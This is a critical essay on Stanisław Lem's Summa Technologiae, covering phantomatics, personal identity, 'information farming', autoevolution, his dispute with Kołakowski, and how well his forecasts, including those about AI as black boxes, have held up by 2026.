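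Lem expects peripheral phantomatics to help train pilots and surgeons and to give many blind people visual experience, but it also worries him. A murderer might plead that he thought he was in a vision. A built-in censor would have to forbid *Hamlet* because the hero stabs Polonius. It also could not tell a would-be martyr from a masochist, because it would control only the stimuli and not what the customer felt.

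Lem does not believe that a whole civilization could withdraw into such machines, because it would die out after one generation. This argument is weak, since engineers who could keep a planet's population alive by feeding it automatically through the blood could presumably arrange for it to have children as well.

### Changing the brain itself

Cerebromatics alters the brain instead of deceiving it. Lem imagines surgeons who add musical talent to a bank clerk called Mr. Smith, or turn him into Napoleon. The operation would require rearranging at least tens of millions of connections, but Lem's main objection is moral. Turning Smith into Napoleon would kill Smith without leaving a corpse, just as rebuilding a dynamo as a pump destroys the dynamo. Smith would still be killed if the surgeons worked gradually. A haystack removed a few blades of grass at a time is eventually gone, even if nobody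 can say when it disappeared.

Lem then complicates the case with two men. The first remembers being Smith the clerk, but after surgery he climbs mountains and lectures at Oxford. A cyberneticist has given the second man Smith's exact character and memories, and the original Smith is dead. The first man is Smith if continuous existence matters more, and the second is if an unchanged personality does. Lem says there is no absolute criterion, and that identity becomes a matter of definition rather than investigation.

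Lem is much warier of telegraphing people, an idea he takes from Norbert Wiener. One machine scans every atom in a traveller's body without harming him, and another destroys the body as it scans. Both send the same description to a receiver, which builds a person from it. Since the traveller who survives the first machine is still at home, Lem concludes that the person at the other end is always a copy rather than a continuation of the traveller. This seems right if identity requires continuous existence. But Lem has just made that criterion optional, so he can't use it to prove that the traveller dies.

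### Growing theories

In Chapter 7, Lem returns to the information barrier. He compares civilization to a ship with enormous engines and no rudder, and wants to automate science before more discoveries pile up. He doubts that a giant electronic brain is the way to do it, because brains regulate bodies very well but can consciously consider only a few variables. A skier's brain controls far more variables on a slalom course than a mathematician's does at his desk.

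Trying every possibility will not work either. Lem says that a computer performing a million operations a second could handle five variables in two hours, but six would take thirty thousand such computers several dozen years. He doesn't explain the jump, but it makes sense if each variable has two values and the computer tests every possible rule connecting them. Five variables have 32 combinations of values, which allow 2³² rules, or about 4.3 billion. Six variables allow 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 18 billion billion, which the thirty thousand computers would need about twenty years to test.

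A fertilized egg solves an extremely complicated problem without any writing. Lem estimates that chemists who tried to set out its development in formulas would run out of space on all the land and oceans of the Earth. He proposes to grow theories in a similar way, and calls the process information farming:

1. Scientists choose a class of phenomena and the variables that seem important.
2. Chemists make several trillion large molecules that grow and change in step with one of these phenomena. The molecules do not all develop alike.
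3. A "sieve" connected to the real phenomenon produces other molecules that record its present state. Growing molecules that match the record bind to it, much as antibodies bind to antigens, and go on to the next sieve. The others drop out.
4. After many rounds, the surviving molecules are working models of that phenomenon. Parallel farms produce models of the others in the class.
5. A second generation of molecules models the first, and each leaves out different variables. Those that leave out something important make wrong predictions and drop out. The survivors are a theory of the whole class.

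Such theories could then compete to produce more general ones. Lem thinks the most general, a theory of everything, would be unattainable.

People can translate the winning molecule's results into their own language and use them without understanding how it works, as a gardener picks apples without knowing how the tree made them. Lem admits that most scientists would think this a sin. He expects their attitude to change, and says a farm could predict the motions of five bodies attracting one another, which mathematicians cannot calculate exactly.

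Lem has no idea how to make the molecules. He compares himself to a Chinese master who taught a pupil to fight dragons, but the pupil could never find one. Better chemistry would not fix the plan's other weakness, which is that scientists must still decide what to farm and which variables to begin with. The information barrier was largely a problem of choosing what to study, so the farm would reduce the work of research without solving that problem.

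### Worlds with inhabitants

A phantomatic machine gives illusions to a visitor from outside, whereas the final sections of chapter 7 concern artificial worlds with inhabitants of their own. Lem prepares for this idea in chapter 5 with an example about Napoleon. Engineers might one day copy Napoleon, but they could not make a Napoleon who flies by flapping his arms unless they built a world in which flapping works. The better they isolated that world from ours, the more its laws could differ. They could even supply it with energy from outside without the inhabitants noticing, so that our laws of thermodynamics would seem not to apply there.

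Lem imagines an opponent who calls this cheating. He replies that nature built a heart, kidneys and a brain into the opponent, who is therefore just as much of a fraud. He adds that nobody knows whether our own universe gets energy from outside.

Lem arrives at an engineered afterlife in the same way. He compares asking where the supernatural world is now to asking where the sewing machine was before there were people. It did not exist yet, but someone could build it. Mathematicians would provide the plans, since a consistent system that describes nothing in our world might describe another one.

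The engineers would not be fully omnipotent, because they would still have to obey the laws of our world and supply the energy. Their actions would therefore seem miraculous only to the inhabitants.

### Redesigning the species

In chapter 8, "A Lampoon of Evolution", Lem reviews evolution as if it were a rival engineer. According to Zylinska's list of his complaints, he finds it opportunistic, shortsighted, miserly, extravagant, chaotic and illogical. Lem gives some of his reasons elsewhere in the book. Evolution repeats the same attempts, as when our ancestors came down to the ground and tried walking on two feet countless times. It has never used nuclear energy in living things, because radiation destroys hereditary information. It also fails to pass on what individuals learn, which Lem illustrates in chapter 7 with a game in which children in grey capes run along a hallway while a marksman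 shoots peas at them. A child who learns to keep low is more likely to get through, but hands on only the cape and the instructions, so the next child has to learn this again.

The most serious charge against evolution is cruelty. Konior quotes a passage in which evolution "buries hecatombs of victims" in its experiments. Lem warns that scientists who learn evolution's methods cannot claim to be merely gathering knowledge.

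Lem wants people to take over from evolution and deliberately redesign their own species, which he calls autoevolution. They would do this mainly by altering chromosomes. Once engineers had learned to synthesize chromosomes, they would first remove the genes that predispose people to disease and combine valuable traits, then add new traits such as gills or a larger brain. Lem also considers making knowledge hereditary, so that children would come to know ten languages and quantum theory as their bodies matured. He sees that a state might use this to breed higher and lower types of people, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but thinks that an inborn knowledge of higher mathematics would not offend human dignity.

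Lem is more reserved about cyborgs, a term the American researchers Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in 1960 for people with built-in devices for living in space. The devices would help an astronaut, but a cyborg still consists of ordinary living cells and its children would be born with unmodified human bodies, so the species would not change.

Majewski reads the whole *Summa* as a project of autoevolution, and as a liberal utopia that assumes science can solve all human problems. Autoevolution is certainly important to the book, since Lem promises in chapter 5 to discuss it, saves that discussion for the last chapter, and it is the most literal way to overtake nature. *Człowiek jako wytwór siebie samego. Lem, transhumanizm i dwie koncepcje autentyczności* later connected Lem's term with transhumanism, the movement that advocates transforming human beings through science and technology.

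Pantocreatics describes the book's subject better than autoevolution does, with the human body as one of many things to rebuild. Lem would probably have given autoevolution more room if it were the main subject. In the English translation, the sections "Reconstructing Man", "Cyborgization" and "The Autoevolutionary Machine" together take up about eight of some 360 pages, or about fifteen with "Reconstructing the Species". The farms, the phantomatic machine and the artificial worlds also do not depend on redesigning people.

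The utopian reading has less support. Lem warns that phantomatics could become "a social plague", and says that the misuse of any technology is a problem of social and political systems. He calls satisfying everyone's basic needs a preparation for the final exam, after which a civilization's mature age begins. Majewski may have in mind Lem's great faith in what engineers can build, but this is different from believing that science can solve every human problem.

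### Human language and the hereditary code

Lem ends the book by comparing human language with the hereditary code. The comparison builds on "Linguistic Engineering", a section of chapter 7 in which he distinguishes languages that people understand from languages that make things happen. He argues that nobody can understand the sentence "my leg hurts" without having had a leg and felt pain, whereas the hereditary code works without being understood. Its sentences are instructions for building organisms, and Lem calls such a sentence true, in a practical sense, if the organism survives.

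In the book's last paragraph, which Konior quotes, Lem marvels that a language with twenty amino acids for letters has produced viruses, tyrannosaurs, hummingbirds and nations. Lem says this language "understands nothing", yet works better than all our wisdom. He thinks people should master it because it "creates philosophers, while ours can only create philosophies." This partly supports Majewski, since people who mastered the hereditary code could rewrite themselves. But they could also write new forests and viruses, which is closer to pantocreatics.

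In the last line, Lem also claims more for the genetic code than he does in chapter 7, where he says that genes make human language possible but do not guarantee it, and that a single person could never create a language. A philosopher needs a language to think in and has to learn it from other people.

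## What did Lem later say he had got right and wrong?

Lem kept returning to the *Summa* for the rest of his life, often to argue with its first important reviewer, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski. The two men knew each other, and Lem told Csicsery-Ronay (1986), in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, that he had probably picked up his taste for armchair philosophy from the editors of a philosophical journal, including Kołakowski.

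### The philosopher and the man in the dinghy

Kołakowski reviewed the book in November 1964 for *Twórczość*, then the most important literary journal in Poland. According to Majewski, he praised its intellectual qualities and admitted that he could not evaluate it properly. He said Lem had mixed information and fantasy so thoroughly that his ideas looked as realistic as plans for a bridge over the Vistula, and "certainly more realistic than new water filters for Warsaw". Kołakowski added that people in Poland dreamed of humbler technology, such as razor blades that shaved and a telephone line to the suburbs that did not cut out.

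Kołakowski's main charge was that Lem was a "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", where "scientist" refers to scientism, an excessive faith in science. He meant that Lem thought technology could in principle solve every real human problem, even if people never found all the solutions. He also accused Lem of reducing people's metaphysical needs to physiology and cybernetics. Majewski thinks the review's tone was most influenced by the pages on religion in "Intelectronics", where Lem says that no religion can do anything for humanity because religion is not empirical knowledge. Kołakowski ended with the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's question about what the results of modern science left of philosophy, and answered, "everything that had been there before."

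Kołakowski may well be right about this, since people can't learn what is worth wanting from a new machine. But that gave him no special authority to predict what engineers would be able to build. Livingston argues that a philosopher can check whether a forecast is coherent, but needs the same facts as everyone else to judge it further.

In his reply in the 1965 discussion of the book in *Studia Filozoficzne*, Lem said he was an ideologist of technocracy only in the way that a man in a dinghy in the middle of the sea can be one. The man believes his journey will end badly unless he makes the best use of his oars, sail and mast. (Majewski's notes date the reply to 1991, but Leś dates the discussion to 1965.)

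This is a good answer to the suggestion that Lem was an enthusiast, and he could have added that the book argues against letting machines govern. But it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a society has only its technology to rely on, as a man in a dinghy has only his equipment. A society also has laws and customs. Lem needed to show that these could not help, and his few remarks in chapter 1 about customs losing their hold are not enough to show it.

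In the same discussion Lem conceded that the book assumed a "maximally rational" kind of person and culture, although people had very rarely behaved this way in history. He said he had turned the exceptions into a norm, which he called bold but not entirely utopian.

### Lem keeps score

Lem did not at first ask readers to judge the *Summa* by its forecasts. In a letter of September 1972, which Majewski quotes, he wrote that he had explored extreme possibilities in it without worrying about how realistic they were. He called himself a "normativist", unlike the futurologists of the day, whose work he thought descriptive.

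Lem later became more interested in whether his forecasts were coming true. Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, mention a paper, "Summa Technologiae after 16 Years", that he gave at a seminar in Kraków. In 1982 he wrote the afterword "Twenty Years Later". A few years after that, he told Csicsery-Ronay that he had been "quite a bit off when it came to details" but had understood "the strategic movements of civilizations" rather well. His examples were genetic engineering and computer science, which he said he had foreseen when some very intelligent people were laughing at his ideas as fairy stories. This is probably the fairest of his verdicts, but it is hard to test, because almost any forecast can look right if the details don't count.

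"Thirty Years Later", which Lem published in the popular science magazine *Wiedza i Życie* in 1991, is much more combative. Virtual reality was then new and widely publicised, and Leś reports that Lem resented the large advance the American writer Howard Rheingold had received for a book about it. Kołakowski had also reprinted his 1964 review in a collection of old essays without revising his opinion.

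About half of Lem's article is excerpts from the *Summa*. He described a simulated helicopter flight so vivid that the passenger might need a real airsickness bag, and asked, "Does not this suffice to prove my predictions accurate?" He accused Kołakowski of never bothering to learn about technology and of believing that philosophy is infallible. He also alluded to Kołakowski's enthusiasm for communism in the 1950s.

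Kołakowski answered in the same magazine later that year. He said he had often mocked the idea of philosophical infallibility himself, and remembered his review as having more praise than criticism. He spent most of the letter making fun of Lem as a prophet unlucky enough to be thirty years early, when fame goes to those who are early by a year or two. He also wrote that vanity is common, but "the art of vanity lies in not showing it".

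Majewski suggests that the quarrel was pointless, because Kołakowski's review had not condemned the book completely and Lem saw only the condemnation. This is fair to Kołakowski, but the quarrel raised a real question about whether virtual reality had confirmed Lem's forecast.

Livingston thinks Lem's prediction had not come true by 1991. He separates a strong claim, that engineers will one day produce an illusion nobody can recognize as artificial, from a weaker one, that they will approximate some experiences, such as the sight and sound of things other than people. The equipment of the time supported only the weaker claim. Users wore a helmet and a glove and saw simplified pictures that were obviously artificial, while Lem's phantomatic machine feeds signals into all the senses at once. Lem admitted in the same article that a complete "phantomatic abduction" was still only a possibility.

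Livingston also doubts that anyone could build the perfect machine. Suppose a man visits his friend John in a simulation and expects to see John's old CD player with a long scratch on it. The machine must show him the scratched CD player, even if he is wrong and John has no such thing. It would therefore have to know all his relevant beliefs, including the false ones. This objection is strong against Lem's boast in 1991 but weaker against the *Summa*, where Lem had already used the sticking desk drawer to show that private memories could reveal the illusion.

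In "Thirty Years Later" Lem also conceded that he had been too optimistic about artificial intelligence. In the chapter on phantomatics, he had said that a Miss World would be easier to imitate than Einstein, and that luckily far more customers would want to chat with her. He now wrote that no machine could yet hold a conversation as an ordinary person can. He compared this to computer chess, in which programs could not yet beat the best players but would one day beat everyone. He was soon proved right about chess, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

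Lem later took back some of his boast about virtual reality as well. In an article for *PC Magazine*, which he collected in *The Mystery of the Chinese Room* (1996), he admitted he had "sinned with triumphalism" after reading excited media reports. He wrote that phantomatics was to the virtual reality of the day what a new Mercedes is to the steam-powered three-wheeler that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. Livingston more or less agrees with him on this point.

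Lem continued to assess his forecasts in two more books of essays, *The Megabit Bomb* (1999) and *The Blink of an Eye* (2000). Swirski (2022), in *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet*, shows how selective he could be. Lem was pleased that his novel *The Magellan Nebula* (1955) had described crystals for storing information, but he did not mention that he had set their invention in the twenty-seventh century. The first compact discs went on sale less than thirty years after the novel was published. But he did admit that the speed at which computers developed had taken him completely by surprise.

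Lem told the critic Stanisław Bereś, who published a book of conversations with him, that the *Summa* was the only one of his non-fiction books that satisfied him. He described George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of the idea of machine intelligence, as decent, but noted that it had come out thirty years after his own book. Leś points out that Dyson was developing ideas from an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, which predates the *Summa* by a century.

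Lem's calmest verdict is a short, undated statement on Lem.pl. It probably comes from the last decade of his life, because it mentions "smart dust", engineers' 1990s name for tiny wireless sensors. He says he was right about biotechnology, including cloning, about virtual reality, and about devices built from individual atoms as houses are built from bricks. He says he left out the question of whether investors would put large sums into biotechnology. He also left out the ethics of future choices, because he had not wanted to deal with the ways biotechnology might serve "the human penchant for evil". He says he was wrong to assume that people would soon create artificial intelligence.

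### How accurate was he?

Lem's claim about atoms is too generous. Manufacturers can now make parts of computer chips only a few dozen atoms wide, but they do this by depositing and etching layers, not by laying atoms like bricks. Smart dust is also far larger than the devices Lem meant, which are built from individual atoms. His claim about biotechnology is better, because people can now read, synthesize and edit genes. Cloning was not his idea, though. Swirski notes that Aldous Huxley had described the mass production of identical human embryos in *Brave New World* more than thirty years earlier.

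Lem's admission about capital fits Majewski's complaint that Lem wrote the *Summa* in a "social vacuum", with hardly any attention to how technology would affect social, political and cultural life. Majewski suggests two reasons for this. Forecasts about society might have brought Lem into conflict with the official ideology and the censor, and Lem probably thought that the laws of physics and logic set some limits on technology, while nothing similar limits society. The first reason is easy to accept, but the second doesn't really justify the omission, because the laws of physics don't determine which of the many possible machines someone will pay for.

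Lem is a little hard on himself about ethics. The steel mill that may ruin its competitors and the government machine that lowers the birth rate are both good examples of moral problems, but the harm in them is accidental. Lem wrote much less about people who would use the new powers to hurt others on purpose, because he had decided in 1964 to assume that people would be rational. Majewski thinks the failure of this assumption was Lem's greatest disappointment in his later years. Lem had expected people's ethical judgement to grow along with their technology.

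Outside assessments of the forecasts vary widely. Polak and Krzanowski call them "remarkably accurate" and credit Lem with predicting developments including the Internet, robotics, superintelligence and computer-generated poetry. They say he did this when the best computers still ran on electron tubes, but manufacturers had been selling transistor computers for several years by 1964. More seriously, they take nearly all their examples from *The Cyberiad*, Lem's comic stories about robot inventors, and do not count his misses. Their article is good evidence that Lem asked the right questions about technology, but it is of little use for judging the accuracy of the *Summa*.

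Swirski is much more sceptical. He compares forecasters to a bad marksman with a machine gun, who will eventually hit the target if he has enough bullets, and whose admirers remember only the hits. He thinks anyone who seriously wants credit for predictions should publish definite claims with deadlines, which Lem did not do. To show how easy looser predictions are, Swirski offers some of his own for the year 1,002,022, including that pets will still be domesticated.

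Swirski also finds it absurd to credit Lem with foreseeing cloning when Lem never mentioned a business like the Argentine company that has cloned about fifty polo ponies. This example proves less than he thinks, because hardly any forecast could meet that standard. The demand for deadlines is harder to answer, since a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* notes that many of Lem's ideas concern the next few thousand years and may become more relevant with time. This is true, but it also means that nobody can judge their accuracy yet.

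Even Swirski calls the *Summa* "remarkably savvy" in places. He thinks Lem came close to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly, eight years before Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed it. He also says Lem appears to have anticipated search engines.

This last claim is popular. A *New Scientist* review, quoted in Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, credits Lem with "the theory of search engines" under the name ariadnology. The word comes from Ariadne, who in Greek myth gave Theseus a thread to guide him out of the labyrinth. An article on Lem's official website explains ariadnology as a guide to the labyrinth of already assembled knowledge.

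There is little evidence for a theory. Majewski finds an extensive description of ariadnology in a later novel, *Observation on the Spot*, from the early 1980s. The novel describes it as the discipline of finding information in an almost infinite collection, and pairs it with ignorantics, which measures how much people do not know because there is too much to read. Swirski includes search engines among the successes that Lem claimed from the early 1960s, but does not say where in the *Summa* they appear.

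Lem saw the need for such a discipline in 1964, because the megabyte bomb is about having more knowledge than anyone can handle. But a search engine also needs a way to index documents automatically and decide which to show first, and none of these accounts attributes one to him, so it is safer to say that he foresaw the problem. Majewski describes his later disappointment with an Internet full of chaotic information that never became knowledge.

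### Artificial intelligence in 2026

Lem's concession about artificial intelligence was reasonable when he made it, but it is less convincing now. By late 2026, AI programs can talk about almost any subject, write working software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. If "soon" meant within a few decades of 1964, he was wrong about the date. But he set no date for the intelligence amplifier in the book. He expected the growth of science to start slowing between about 1994 and 2034 and proposed the amplifier as one way of coping, so the programs have arrived about when he thought people would need them.

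The 1991 concession has aged in a similar way. Programs learned to chat like ordinary people before they could do original mathematics, roughly the order Lem had suggested with Miss World and Einstein.

Lem did better on how such machines would work. He argued that nobody could write a program for something cleverer than its author, and that engineers would have to treat the amplifier as a black box. In the 1965 discussion, Wacław Mejbaum attacked the idea of black boxes so strongly that Lem was astonished. Today's leading AI programs are largely black boxes. Engineers write the procedure for training a neural network, a system of simple connected units, but the training sets the strengths of billions of connections. Nobody can fully explain how the finished network arrives at its answers.

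*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* goes further and credits Lem with anticipating this kind of training, called deep learning, because he expected machine intelligence to evolve rather than be designed. The essay cites the last line of the *Summa*, about creating philosophers instead of philosophies, but inserts the word "design" where Lem was talking about human language. The sections on the intelligence amplifier and the black box are better evidence for the claim.

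But the match is partial. Evolution produces variations blindly and keeps the ones that survive, while deep learning calculates which changes to the connections will reduce the network's errors. Lem also looked for his black boxes in self-organizing materials, such as the aquarium of ciliates, rather than in software running on digital chips. He did not expect the machines to learn mainly from huge amounts of human writing.

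Majewski thinks "Intelectronics" has aged worst of all the chapters, because computers developed in a completely different direction. His book came out in Polish in 2007 and in English in 2018, and his judgement was fair for the age of personal computers. He says a smartphone is nearly one of Lem's black boxes, since only specialists understand it, but it is not an intelligence amplifier. The AI programs of 2026 fit Lem's description much better, because even specialists do not fully understand them and people use them to solve problems they could not solve alone.

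Majewski's judgement still holds for the social side of the chapter. Lem thought mostly about how machines in charge of people would affect them. He did not foresee that private companies would build artificial intelligence with investors' money and sell it to the public by subscription.
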